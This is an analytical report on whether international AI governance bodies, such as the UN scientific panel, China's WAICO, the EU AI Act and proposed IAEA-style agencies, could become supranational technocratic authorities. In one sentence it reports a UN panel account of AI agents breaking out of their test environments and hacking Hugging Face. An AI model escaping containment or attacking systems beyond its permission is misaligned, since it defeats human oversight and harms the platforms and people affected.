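# Whether international AI governance bodies risk becoming supranational technocratic authorities

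## The argument and the terms it uses

On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to construct a "globalist scheme" to control artificial intelligence (AI), according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The day before, 22 leaders and ministers, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, had called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI models. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published, also includes their request that UN members explore creating an international institution that could set and verify standards.

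Trump's phrase is a politician's version of an argument that some public-choice and libertarian scholars have made about international regulators for decades. They hold that such bodies gain power when people fear a crisis, keep it after the fear passes, and answer to no electorate. If they are right, an AI governance body could become a supranational technocratic authority, in which unelected experts give orders that governments must obey. Each word in that label has a narrower meaning than it has in speeches, and some of the disagreement comes from people using the words differently.

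An international organisation is a standing body that states create by agreement, with its own organs and usually its own staff. Most start with a treaty that sets out what the organisation may do and how its members vote. The treaty binds only the states that ratify it (formally accept it under their own domestic procedures). An existing organisation can also create a new body by resolution, without a new treaty. Funding comes from membership dues, often scaled to the size of each member's economy, and from voluntary contributions, which a donor can tie to projects it chooses. A state that wants to leave normally gives notice and waits out a fixed period, as the United Kingdom did before it left the European Union in 2020. Short of leaving, a state can withhold its dues, or ignore a decision and accept the consequences. *The Rising Authority of International Organisations* (2017), from the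 Hamburg research institute GIGA, notes that member governments acting together can curtail an organisation or abolish it.

Public choice is the study of politics on the assumption that officials and voters pursue their own interests, as people do in markets. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock did much to found it in the 1960s. A public-choice scholar studying a regulator looks at what its officials stand to gain, such as a larger budget, more staff or a longer career. Libertarianism is a political philosophy that puts individual liberty first and holds that coercion by any government needs special justification. Many scholars hold both, but an economist can use public choice to explain behaviour without accepting libertarian views about what is right. For example, an economist can expect every regulator to seek a bigger budget and still want the regulator to exist.

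### Authority, delegation and pooling

Authority is a recognised right to make decisions that others must follow even when they disagree. It does not require perfect obedience. As the political scientists Hooghe and Marks (2014) point out in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, drivers break speed limits, but the limits keep their authority because people broadly accept the rules for dealing with those who break them. International organisations have mostly legal authority. Formal rules establish it, attach it to posts rather than persons, and limit who may decide what for whom, though critics doubt that these limits will hold.

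States can give an organisation authority through delegation or pooling, which Hooghe and Marks treat as separate dimensions. In delegation, states hand decisions or tasks to the organisation's own staff or to other bodies that states do not run, such as a court. In pooling, states decide together by a vote that can bind the states that lose it. Hooghe and Marks measure pooling by the voting rule, whether each state must still ratify the result, and whether the result is binding.

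The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, pools a great deal of authority but delegates little. Its member states adopt regulations by simple majority, while its staff of about 300 mostly do secretarial work for committees of governments. The Andean Community, a bloc of South American countries, does nearly the reverse. Its secretariat drafts legislation, prepares the budget and can take a member state to court, but governments have kept their veto over final decisions. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation scores zero on both delegation and pooling. Across the 72 organisations that Hooghe and Marks scored for 2010, the two measures were almost uncorrelated (0.02).

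Delegation creates a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests when you cannot fully watch them. A secretariat, for example, may pursue its own agenda. Pooling creates no such agent, but it lets other governments outvote yours. The political scientist David Lake, whom Hooghe and Marks quote, thought that much of the worry about international organisations is really about pooling, though popular debate often loses the distinction. A government that loses a vote at the IMO has lost to other governments, not to technocrats, so an argument about self-interested officials does little to explain its defeat.

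States seldom combine extensive delegation to an organisation's staff with extensive pooling of decisions through majority votes. Hooghe and Marks found that organisations with many members tend to have more of both, but that a broader range of policies goes with more delegation and less pooling. GIGA's explanation is that governments surrender the veto only when they can be sure that this affects only a small and fairly technical part of their business. Neither study deals with AI, but by extrapolation, a worldwide body with a narrow job, such as setting test standards for AI models, would probably look like the IMO, with majority votes and a modest staff. A body with a broad remit over AI in the economy, the military and the media would probably have a more powerful secretariat and leave each state its veto. GIGA cites the European Union and the World Trade Organization (WTO) as exceptions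 that have the combination critics fear most, a strong staff and binding majority votes.

### Supranational and technocratic

A body is supranational if it can bind a member state to a decision without any consent from that state beyond its original agreement to join. Either delegation or pooling can produce this result. In 1991, Robert Keohane and Stanley Hoffmann described the European Community as "supranationality without supranational institutions", because a council of governments made the crucial decisions by qualified majority vote.

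A body is technocratic if appointed experts run it and base their claim to decide on knowledge rather than election. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is technocratic. The General Assembly created it in 2025, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is its co-chair, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). In September 2026 the panel published an account of how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Governments may find such an account persuasive, but they don't have to act on it, so the panel is not supranational.

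The UN Security Council, by contrast, is supranational but not technocratic. Its members are 15 states, whose diplomats vote as their governments instruct, and nobody holds a seat because of expertise. Its emergency powers under the UN Charter let it impose obligations on all UN members, most of which have no vote in the decision. The European Court of Justice is both supranational and technocratic, since its appointed lawyers hand down judgments that bind governments. Critics predict that a body for AI would come to resemble the court more than the panel.

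### The five premises

Few public-choice scholars have written specifically about international AI bodies, so this report assembles the argument from their general theory and from what critics say about AI regulation. The argument has five premises.

1. Incentive. The officials and backers of an international body gain from its growth, and voters cannot watch it closely enough to stop them.
2. Crisis. A perceived emergency lets the body take powers that states would refuse it in normal times.
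3. Persistence. The body does not fully give those powers back when the emergency ends.
4. AI. The governance of AI is especially exposed to this sequence.
5. Comparison. The result is worse than what would happen without the body.

The incentive premise makes two empirical claims, and either could be false on its own. The claim about officials would be weaker if secretariats turned down new tasks, or if governments demanded the growth and staff merely accepted it. International organisations have gained authority. GIGA's researchers tracked 51 of them from 1975 to 2010, on scales where zero means none, and found that the average delegation score rose from 0.16 to 0.24 and the average pooling score from 0.28 to 0.35, with most of the increase after 1992. But they attribute the rise to governments' need to cooperate across borders, demands from non-governmental groups for a say, and organisations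 copying one another's designs. They do not list officials' desire for larger budgets as a cause, although the European Union's promotion of its own model abroad comes close. The scores alone cannot show whether this explanation or the incentive premise is right, because both predict growth.

As for voters, the premise would weaken if public scrutiny rose with an organisation's power, and GIGA reports that this has happened to some extent. WTO decisions reached further into domestic regulation than those of its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and drew large, recurrent protests. Many organisations have responded to critics by becoming more open, for instance by publishing meeting minutes. However, this scrutiny comes from protesters and campaigners, and is much weaker than the power to vote officials out.

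The crisis premise concerns authority leaps, which are sudden enlargements of an organisation's powers justified by an emergency, rather than mission creep, the slow, small enlargement of what an organisation does. The premise also makes a counterfactual claim, that states would have refused the same powers in calm times. Cases in which states granted comparable powers without an emergency would count against it, as would emergencies that produced no new powers. The history of the IMO offers evidence on both sides. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground in 1967, states added marine pollution to the organisation's work. Since 1972, however, the IMO has routinely used a procedure under which a member counts as having ratified a rule unless it objects within a set time. Hooghe and Marks attribute that change to the growth in membership, which had made it hard to collect ratifications from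 two-thirds of the members. Although no disaster prompted it, the procedure arguably loosened national control more than the addition of marine pollution had.

The persistence premise describes a ratchet effect, in which power rises during a crisis and afterwards falls only part of the way back. Testing it requires knowing how much power a body had before the crisis, at its height and after it. Rollback, the removal or containment of powers taken in an emergency, counts against the premise. The Southern African Development Community provides a case in which states took authority away from an international body. Its members set up a tribunal on the European model in 2006. When the tribunal ruled against Zimbabwe in a human rights case, Robert Mugabe's government refused to comply and gathered a coalition that first sidelined the tribunal and then abolished it. The case shows that international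 authority can shrink, but it is weaker evidence about ratchets because the tribunal had not acquired its powers in an emergency. Few libertarians would welcome the outcome, since a government destroyed a court to escape a human rights judgment.

Persistence is also hard to interpret. Powers can outlast a crisis because officials cling to them or because the danger remains. The IMO still deals with marine pollution, but tankers carrying oil still pose a risk of it. Whether to call a retained power a ratchet or a sensible precaution is partly a value judgement about whether the power was worth having.

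The AI premise applies the general theory to a new subject, mostly by inference. One might argue that nobody can declare the emergency over because the feared disaster lies in the future, and that voters would depend on the people running the body because only specialists can judge how near the disaster is. The premise is an empirical forecast, and it would lose support if alarm about AI kept producing weak institutions, as it mostly has so far. The Bangladeshi news agency UNB reported that three early international summits, in Britain, South Korea and France, ended in non-binding pledges. The September 2026 call went further by demanding mandatory tests, but its signatories asked UN members only to "explore creating" an institution, and neither the United States nor China supported it, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026). A critic can reply that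 the emergency that would change governments' minds has not happened yet. That may be true, but the critic should then say in advance how large an emergency would count as a test.

The comparison premise mixes fact and value more than the others do. Part of it is a forecast of what governments would do without an international body. They might leave AI alone, each impose their own controls, or let a few companies or states become dominant. The rest is a judgment about how much liberty or national self-government to give up for a given reduction in the risk of catastrophe, and people who agree on every probability can still disagree about that. If the alternative proved more coercive and less accountable than the body would have been, that would count heavily against the premise, because the alternative would be worse even by the critics' own standard. But evidence that the body saved lives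 would not be decisive for someone who holds that no unelected official may issue such orders at all.

The conclusion depends most on this last premise, the comparison. Someone could accept that international bodies grow, that crises speed their growth and that AI lends itself to such growth, and still think the outcome better than an uncontrolled race. The comparison could also be true if the other premises were false, since a body that never gained any power might just waste money and time.

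### Too strong and useless

Critics often accuse international bodies of being both too strong and useless, sometimes in the same speech. In his speech attacking the "globalist scheme", Trump also complained that the UN's Human Rights Council had little to say about the persecution of Christians, as Griffing (2026) reported in *‘Craven Hypocrites!’ Trump Rages at UN Officials in Wild UN Speech*. The two complaints are consistent because the first was about a body that might be created, while the second was about an existing one.

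Both charges can be true of the same body. Its power may apply unevenly. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a resolution, so the Council can bind small states but not the states with the largest arsenals. An AI body that restricted companies in law-abiding countries while developers elsewhere carried on would be oppressive to those companies and do little to reduce the danger. Giving a body more authority can also make it less effective. GIGA's researchers concluded that this happened with the southern African tribunal, whose added power provoked the backlash that destroyed it. Or a body may be ineffective at first and overly powerful later, if its supporters cite its failure as a reason to enlarge it.

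The charges do conflict when a critic makes them about the same body, the same targets and the same time. An AI agency that no government or company would obey could not stifle the AI industry. Past experience also makes a strong but useless body less likely than critics suppose. GIGA reports that more independent organisations have been more successful at goals such as mitigating armed conflict and monitoring human rights. It also reports that the WTO achieved better compliance with trade rules than its predecessor, which had less power to sanction. If strength and usefulness usually rise together, a critic who expects an AI body to be strong but not useful needs a reason specific to AI.

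The two criticisms also call for different remedies. An agency too weak to verify anything needs better access and firmer voting rules, while one that is too strong needs a narrower mandate and easier exit for its members. A critic who makes both criticisms has to say which powers to cut and which to expand, or argue that having no agency would be at least as good as any possible design.

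## What powers international AI bodies have and which have been proposed

Whether an AI body could tell governments what to do depends largely on the powers its founding text gives it. The definitions of authority, delegation and pooling lead to five questions about any such text.

1. Binding. Can the body impose a decision on a member state that objects?
2. Inspection. Can its staff examine a laboratory or data centre without seeking permission for each visit?
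3. Punishment. Can it fine, suspend or otherwise penalise those who disobey?
4. Mandate. Can it widen its own powers without the consent of every member?
5. Money. Can it raise income that its members cannot withhold?

A body that can bind an objecting member is supranational by definition. How much that matters in practice depends on whether the body can inspect and punish, because an order that nobody checks or enforces is easy to ignore. A body that controls neither its mandate nor its income can expand only when governments agree, so self-interested officials are a less likely cause of its expansion. The five answers do not show whether appointed officials or governments make the decisions, so that is a separate question for each body.

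These five questions are much less detailed than existing scholarly measures. *Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe and Marks, 2016) scores pooling and delegation in 76 organisations for each year from 1950 or their founding to 2010. It makes between 57 and 134 observations a year for each organisation, depending on how many organs and policy processes the organisation has. But the AI bodies are so new, and their founding texts so short, that there is not yet much more to score.

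### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created both of the UN's bodies for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, through one resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025 and confined both bodies to non-military uses of AI.

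The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General proposes a list and the Assembly appoints from it, with no more than two members from any one country or employer. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and UN employees cannot serve. The first members' term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Their main job is to write one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They may also write thematic briefs when they think it necessary, which gives them some freedom to choose which issues to raise with governments.

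The resolution gives the panel no budget. The UN's staff must support it from existing resources, and states, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which the UN must publish. The panel also cannot extend its own term. The Assembly "may" decide whether the panel continues during a review at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. This is weaker than a sunset clause, which ends a body unless it is renewed, because nothing in the resolution abolishes the panel if the Assembly does nothing. Someone who holds the persistence premise could reasonably object to that wording.

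The Global Dialogue is a meeting of governments, companies and other groups that lasts up to two days a year. Its co-chairs write a summary, and nobody votes. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, at which the panel released a preliminary report. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, also announced four initiatives there, including a Global Fund for AI and a pledge on child safety. He launched them as Secretary-General, and the resolution gives the Dialogue no means of making any state join or pay for them, though using a discussion forum to launch programmes looks a little like mission creep.

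The resolution also requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, to consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The London think tank Chatham House warns that the UN's practice of deciding by consensus tends to weaken such texts until every state can accept them. A critic of UN power might find that reassuring, because it means any state can block a text it opposes.

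### The network of institutes and the European convention

Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and these institutes belong to an international network. The network has no treaty and grew out of a statement of intent that governments signed in Seoul in May 2024. It first met in San Francisco that November, with nine countries and the European Union as members. The members compare testing methods and have run joint tests. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

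The network of national AI institutes takes no binding votes and has no inspectors. The institutes themselves hold the money and expertise, and both are modest. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it announced its institute in 2023, which Chatham House puts at less than the large private laboratories spend in a week. Regulators mostly depend on what developers report about themselves or on voluntary agreements for access to models. The institutes can seldom compel companies in their own countries to disclose information or allow access to their models, so they cannot give the network that power.

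The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* has more legal weight because it is a treaty. It opened for signature in September 2024, and states outside Europe can also join. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Parties to the convention must make sure that AI systems used by public authorities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they can choose how to deal with private companies and need not apply the convention to national security.

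Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, each party sets up its own oversight and reports on its performance to a conference of all the parties. The conference can discuss the report but cannot send inspectors or impose fines. An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. The Council's existing secretariat supports the conference, and parties from outside the organisation contribute to the cost.

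The convention would let governments police themselves, yet it still has no legal force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In August 2026, two years after the signing ceremony, the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) wrote that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

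The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only new worldwide AI body with its own treaty, council, secretariat and membership dues. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Its headquarters will also be in Shanghai.

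Membership is open to any state whose application the council approves. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, lists 37 members as of August in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026): 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Neither the United States nor any EU country is a member. Membership had risen to 38 by November, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

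These are founding members of an organisation that may not yet legally exist, because its agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Cao and Sun reported in early November that China had been the first to ratify. Kazakov (2026) reports in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* that Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November. At least two states had therefore accepted it by then.

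Under the agreement, which Magliveras has gone through article by article, WAICO's stated functions are cooperative. It is to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, train people, encourage open-source software, and "align and coordinate" members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards. It deals only with civilian AI. None of these functions would allow its staff to inspect a laboratory or penalise a member.

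The voting rule is stronger than the functions suggest. The council, in which every member state sits, tries for consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 full members, a meeting would need 26, and 18 votes, fewer than half of the full membership, would then be enough to carry a decision.

Under this rule, an organisation with only three members would have a quorum of two, and if one of those two abstained, the other could decide alone. Magliveras fears that such an organisation would be little more than a bilateral arrangement. He says that with 29 members, 13 votes would be enough to pass a decision, but the quorum would be 20, and two-thirds of 20 is just over 13, so it would take 14.

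It is unclear what such a vote could bind anyone to do. Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. If he is right, an outvoted member could be bound by a rule it opposed, and WAICO would be supranational through pooling. But the functions he lists do not clearly include making binding rules for members' AI industries. Contrary to the pattern Hooghe and Marks found, WAICO combines a broad remit with majority voting, perhaps because its founders thought a vote could impose little on them.

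WAICO has more financial independence than any other new AI body. Its members will pay annual dues on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten classes of countries and another for the least developed. The council has not yet set the dues. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. It may earn revenue from cooperative projects too, which Magliveras takes to mean that it could sell services. A member can leave on a year's notice but must pay what it already owes.

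Governments make WAICO's decisions, so it is not technocratic. The more obvious danger is that one government will dominate it. SESEC points out that most of WAICO's members have limited technical capacity, and leaves open whether they will shape its standards or adopt Chinese ones.

### Why the strongest powers are European

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only AI regime with supranational enforcement. It is a regulation, so it applies in all 27 member states without national parliaments having to pass it. A qualified majority of governments (at least 55 per cent of the states, with at least 65 per cent of the population) can adopt such a law jointly with the European Parliament, and it then binds the governments that voted against it. All 27 governments endorsed the final text of the AI Act.

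The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. From August 2026 it can demand documents from a developer, conduct its own evaluation of a model, including by requesting the source code, and order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a member government fails to apply the Act, the Commission can take that government to the European Court of Justice, which can also impose fines.

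The Commission also has a little control over its own mandate. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and places extra obligations on the model's developer. The Commission can change that threshold, and so change how many companies have those obligations. Parliament or a qualified majority of governments can block a change, and either can revoke the Commission's power to make one. Member governments control revenue more tightly. The EU has its own income, such as customs duties, but members must agree unanimously to create a new source.

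Appointed officials who can examine, order and fine come fairly close to the critics' description, but directly elected members of the European Parliament helped write the law and can withdraw some of those powers. A critic may answer that few voters choose these members with AI in mind. That is a fair point about how well voters supervise the Commission, though it also applies to most national regulators.

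The regime is regional because its legal force comes from EU treaties that are not about AI. Over several decades, member states had accepted a common court, majority voting and the primacy of EU law, and the AI Act drew on them. No worldwide organisation has comparable authority for a new AI law to draw on. The Act applies to American and Chinese companies only if they sell in the EU or if people there use their systems' output. The Commission cannot give orders to the US government or stop a developer from training a model that never enters the European market.

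The EU AI Act has limits even within the EU. Chatham House reports that France and Germany successfully lobbied for weaker requirements on the largest models, and that the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the Act. Most large AI companies have agreed to follow a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply.

The table applies the five questions to each of these bodies.

| Body | Binds an objecting member? | Inspects? | Punishes? | Widens its own mandate? | Raises its own money? | Who decides? |
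| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN scientific panel | No | No | No | No, but chooses topics for briefs | No; may receive gifts | Appointed experts |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | No | No | No; may receive gifts | Takes no decisions |
| Network of institutes | No | No | No | Only if members agree | No | National institutes |
| Council of Europe convention | No | No | No | No; every party must accept an amendment | No | Governments |
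| WAICO | Unclear | No | No | Can add subsidiary bodies | Partly: gifts and project revenue | Governments |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slightly, subject to a veto | Partly, within limits that members set | Commission officials, under a law that governments and parliament passed |

No worldwide body in the table has a clear yes in any of the first three columns.

### The proposals, from weakest to strongest

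Many people consider this too little, and since 2023 they have proposed bodies ranging from a panel of scientists to an agency that could shut down data centres. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and ten co-authors, compares four models. The mildest is a Commission on Frontier AI, which "facilitates expert consensus on opportunities and risks from advanced AI". It would write reports, much as the UN's panel now does, so governments have already adopted something close to this proposal. For such a commission, the answer to all five questions is no.

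A standards body would go further. Ho and his co-authors described an Advanced AI Governance Organization that "sets international standards to manage global threats from advanced models" and helps countries apply them. A standard might specify, for example, which tests a developer must run before releasing a model. The treaty would determine whether such standards are binding. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopts standards for aircraft and airports by a two-thirds vote, but a country that cannot or will not follow one can notify the agency of the difference and keep its own practice.

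The description of this organisation ends by saying that it also "possibly monitors compliance with a future governance regime". With that role, its staff would judge whether a country or a company has broken the rules, and governments may act on their findings, whereas without it they would draft documents that governments can ignore. Because of the word "possibly", a critic and a defender of the proposal could have quite different agencies in mind.

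The other two models in the comparison would not regulate. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and spread access to it, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi does for vaccines. An AI Safety Project would gather researchers in a large joint laboratory modelled on the particle physics centre CERN. Neither would give orders, so they raise little concern under the five questions. But both would need a lot of money, and a public-choice scholar would probably ask whether either could ever close once it had staff, buildings and suppliers who depended on it.

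The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Anka Reuel called for an International Agency for AI in *The Economist* in April 2023. They wanted it to be "global, neutral, non-profit", with support from governments, large technology companies, academics and the wider public. Its task would be "collaboratively finding governance and technical solutions" that promote safe and peaceful AI, wording that includes no power to compel anyone.

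Marcus and Reuel left room for stronger powers. They offered as precedents the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has rights of inspection, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which they presented as a softer model with less emphasis on enforcement. They thought that choosing between the two would take time, so their agency could fall anywhere from the weak end of the range to the middle. An objection to their agency is therefore mainly an objection to the IAEA model, or to the chance that an agency modeled on ICAO would come to resemble the IAEA.

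In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI systems. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would come under an international authority that could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards" and "place restrictions on degrees of deployment and levels of security".

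The last of these powers, restricting how widely a company deploys an AI product, goes beyond those of the IAEA, on which the proposal was modeled. IAEA inspectors verify that nuclear material has not gone into weapons, under agreements that states have accepted. The agency does not decide how many power stations a country may open, and its safety standards are mostly advisory. An official who could restrict AI deployment would be more like a national drug regulator than a nuclear inspector. The comparison with the IAEA made the proposal sound more familiar and more modest than it was.

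OpenAI's leaders did propose limiting the authority to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and leaving individual countries to decide questions such as what an AI may say. They did not explain who would enforce that limit, how the authority would make decisions, or what would happen to a state that refused entry to its inspectors. These gaps are unsurprising in a blog post of a few hundred words, but the answers to the five questions depend on how they are filled.

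In September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers called on UN members to explore an institution that would both set standards and verify compliance with them. Its powers would fall between those of a standards body and those of the inspectorate OpenAI proposed.

The strongest proposal is a treaty to prevent superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that considers such AI likely to cause human extinction, published the draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would "restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research". The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU adds duties, and would place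 runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision.

The draft gives a new technical body access to chips and data centres across the member countries. States would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of the leading AI chips of 2022 into facilities that the body can monitor. The research ban covers work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, so it could stop even an academic from pursuing or publishing an idea about more efficient training. The technical body could also revise the thresholds as methods improve, which gives it some say over its own mandate.

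The draft leaves punishment to the member states. They could take "protective actions" against a country heading for superintelligence, even one that had never joined. These could extend up to seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

| Proposal | Binds an objecting member? | Inspects? | Punishes? | Widens its own mandate? | Raises its own money? |
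| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science panel | No | No | No | No | No |
| Standards body without monitoring | Depends on the treaty | No | No | Not specified | Not specified |
| Marcus and Reuel's agency | Not specified | Possibly | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Standards body with monitoring | Depends on the treaty | Yes, in some form | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
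| OpenAI's inspectorate | Implied | Yes | Implied | Not specified | Not specified |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes, through member states | Partly, by revising thresholds | No levy proposed |

The column on money is nearly empty. People who design AI agencies have thought hard about what the agency should stop but much less about who would pay for it, although a public-choice scholar would examine the budget among the first things.

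### Where the critics' description begins to fit

The critics' description does not fit a science panel, a standards body whose members can opt out, or the collaborative version of Marcus and Reuel's agency. Monitoring is the borderline case. An inspector who can only report gives no orders, but a damaging report can lead governments to impose sanctions, and a country that expects sanctions may comply as if ordered to.

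The description "supranational technocratic authority" starts to become accurate with the power to restrict deployment, which OpenAI's text proposes. An agency with that power would be supranational because its officials could forbid a company to release a product, and the company's own government would have agreed in advance not to overrule them. It would also be technocratic if its own staff made the decision, but OpenAI's leaders left undecided who would make it.

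MIRI's draft fits "supranational" better than any other proposal, but it fits "technocratic" less well. Experts would run the monitoring, while states would carry out the punishment, and the two most powerful states, the United States and China, would lead the coalition. A small country suspected of breaking the rules would have more to fear from those two than from a secretariat. Libertarians have plenty of reason to object to that, but the theory that officials want larger budgets would not explain it. One could reply that whoever certifies a violation holds the real power, especially if the evidence is secret and only specialists can read it. That argument has some force, and it means that who can see and challenge the technical body's evidence matters more than who commands the aircraft.

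Nothing governments have set up at the global level comes near this threshold, so the critics' description is currently a prediction, and the obstacles to crossing the threshold are large. According to Chatham House, the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to the inner workings of its models. Magliveras notes that UN members are not discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

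Chatham House nevertheless expects that a substantial system of AI governance may emerge "only in response to a crisis situation". Its analysts wish governments would act sooner. Libertarian critics, who would regret earlier action, also expect governance to follow a crisis. After a disaster, governments would probably turn to an existing proposal, and those available include proposals for international bodies with stronger powers.

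### Influence without formal power

A critic can object that the five questions are the wrong test of power, because an advisory body that never binds anyone may still end up writing the law when national officials copy its texts. This does happen with AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, issued a non-binding recommendation on AI in 2019 and later revised it. The Council of Europe convention defines an AI system in almost the same words as the revised recommendation, and the definition in the EU's AI Act is close to it. This borrowing matters because the definition determines which products a law covers.

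Trade law can give a voluntary standard more force than the body that wrote it could. In 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body for food standards, approved safe levels for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. Codex standards are voluntary, but a WTO agreement that took effect the same year requires countries either to base their food-safety rules on such standards or to justify stricter ones scientifically. The United States and Canada challenged the EU's ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle, which was stricter than the Codex standards. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that the EU, which then had 15 member countries, had not supported the ban with an adequate risk assessment.

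The rest of the case gives the critics less support, because the judges also held that a country may choose more protection than Codex recommends if it can show scientific grounds. The EU kept its ban and faced retaliatory tariffs for years. The standard made noncompliance expensive but still possible, so it had real influence but not authority.

Something similar could happen with AI. Another WTO agreement already requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for their purpose. If a new body issued standards for testing AI models, a country with stricter or otherwise different tests might have to defend them in a trade dispute, even if the body's charter called its standards voluntary. The power of an AI standards body therefore depends on other treaties that refer to international standards as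 well as on its own charter.

Chatham House finds that the "Brussels effect", the tendency of other countries to follow EU rules, has yet to appear in AI, and that many likely imitators have moved away from strict regulation or turned to deals with the United States or China. If so few countries have followed a binding law backed by a market of some 450 million people, national parliaments are unlikely to adopt a UN panel's advice widely. A parliament that does copy a standard can change the text first and repeal it later, and voters can punish it for either decision.

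That safeguard depends on the parliament's ability to judge what it is copying. A country with its own testing institute can examine an international standard and reject the parts it dislikes. According to SESEC, many WAICO members have no such institute, so they may have nothing to compare the standard with. An advisory body could therefore have the most influence over the states least able to question it, and almost none over the two countries where companies build the most powerful models.

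## Why public-choice scholars expect international bodies to grow, and whether they do

Critics expect AI bodies to outgrow their founding texts, partly because the officials who run them have incentives to expand them. The German economist Roland Vaubel did much of the work behind this argument. Until the 1980s, most scholars treated an international organisation as a tool of its member states. Vaubel and the Swiss economist Bruno Frey also took into account officials' own interests, including their pay, careers and opinions, as Dreher and Lang recount in *The Political Economy of International Organizations* (2016).

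### From the voter to the official

In Vaubel's theory, a principal-agent problem repeats at each step between a citizen and an international official. *Staff Growth in International Organizations* (Vaubel, Dreher and Soylu, 2003) describes two stages, in which governments act imperfectly for voters and international organisations act imperfectly for governments. The full chain runs from voters to parliaments, governments, the delegates on an organisation's council, and finally its staff.

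Control is weak from the start because voters have little reason to learn what an international body does. One vote almost never decides an election, and people vote on issues such as prices and schools rather than on the International Maritime Organization. A voter who studied that organization's budget would spend time without changing anything. Economists call staying uninformed for this reason rational ignorance. It affects domestic policy too, but information about international bodies is harder to get. Dreher and Lang add that voters are less likely to punish politicians for a scandal in an international agency than in a national one.

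Members of parliament who answer to such voters gain little by studying the subject. They also get involved late, because governments usually negotiate a treaty in private and then present parliament with a finished text. Parliament can seldom amend that text, so if it dislikes one clause, it usually has to accept the clause or reject the whole agreement.

A government, in turn, cannot follow dozens of organisations closely, so it sends delegates, who may have interests of their own. Some hope for a senior post in the organisation they help design or oversee. Walter Hallstein largely designed the treaty that created the European Economic Community and then became the first president of its Commission. The pay can also attract them. Vaubel and colleagues cite research from 1985 and 1991 that put after-tax salaries at several international organisations at least 50 per cent higher than those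 of comparable national officials.

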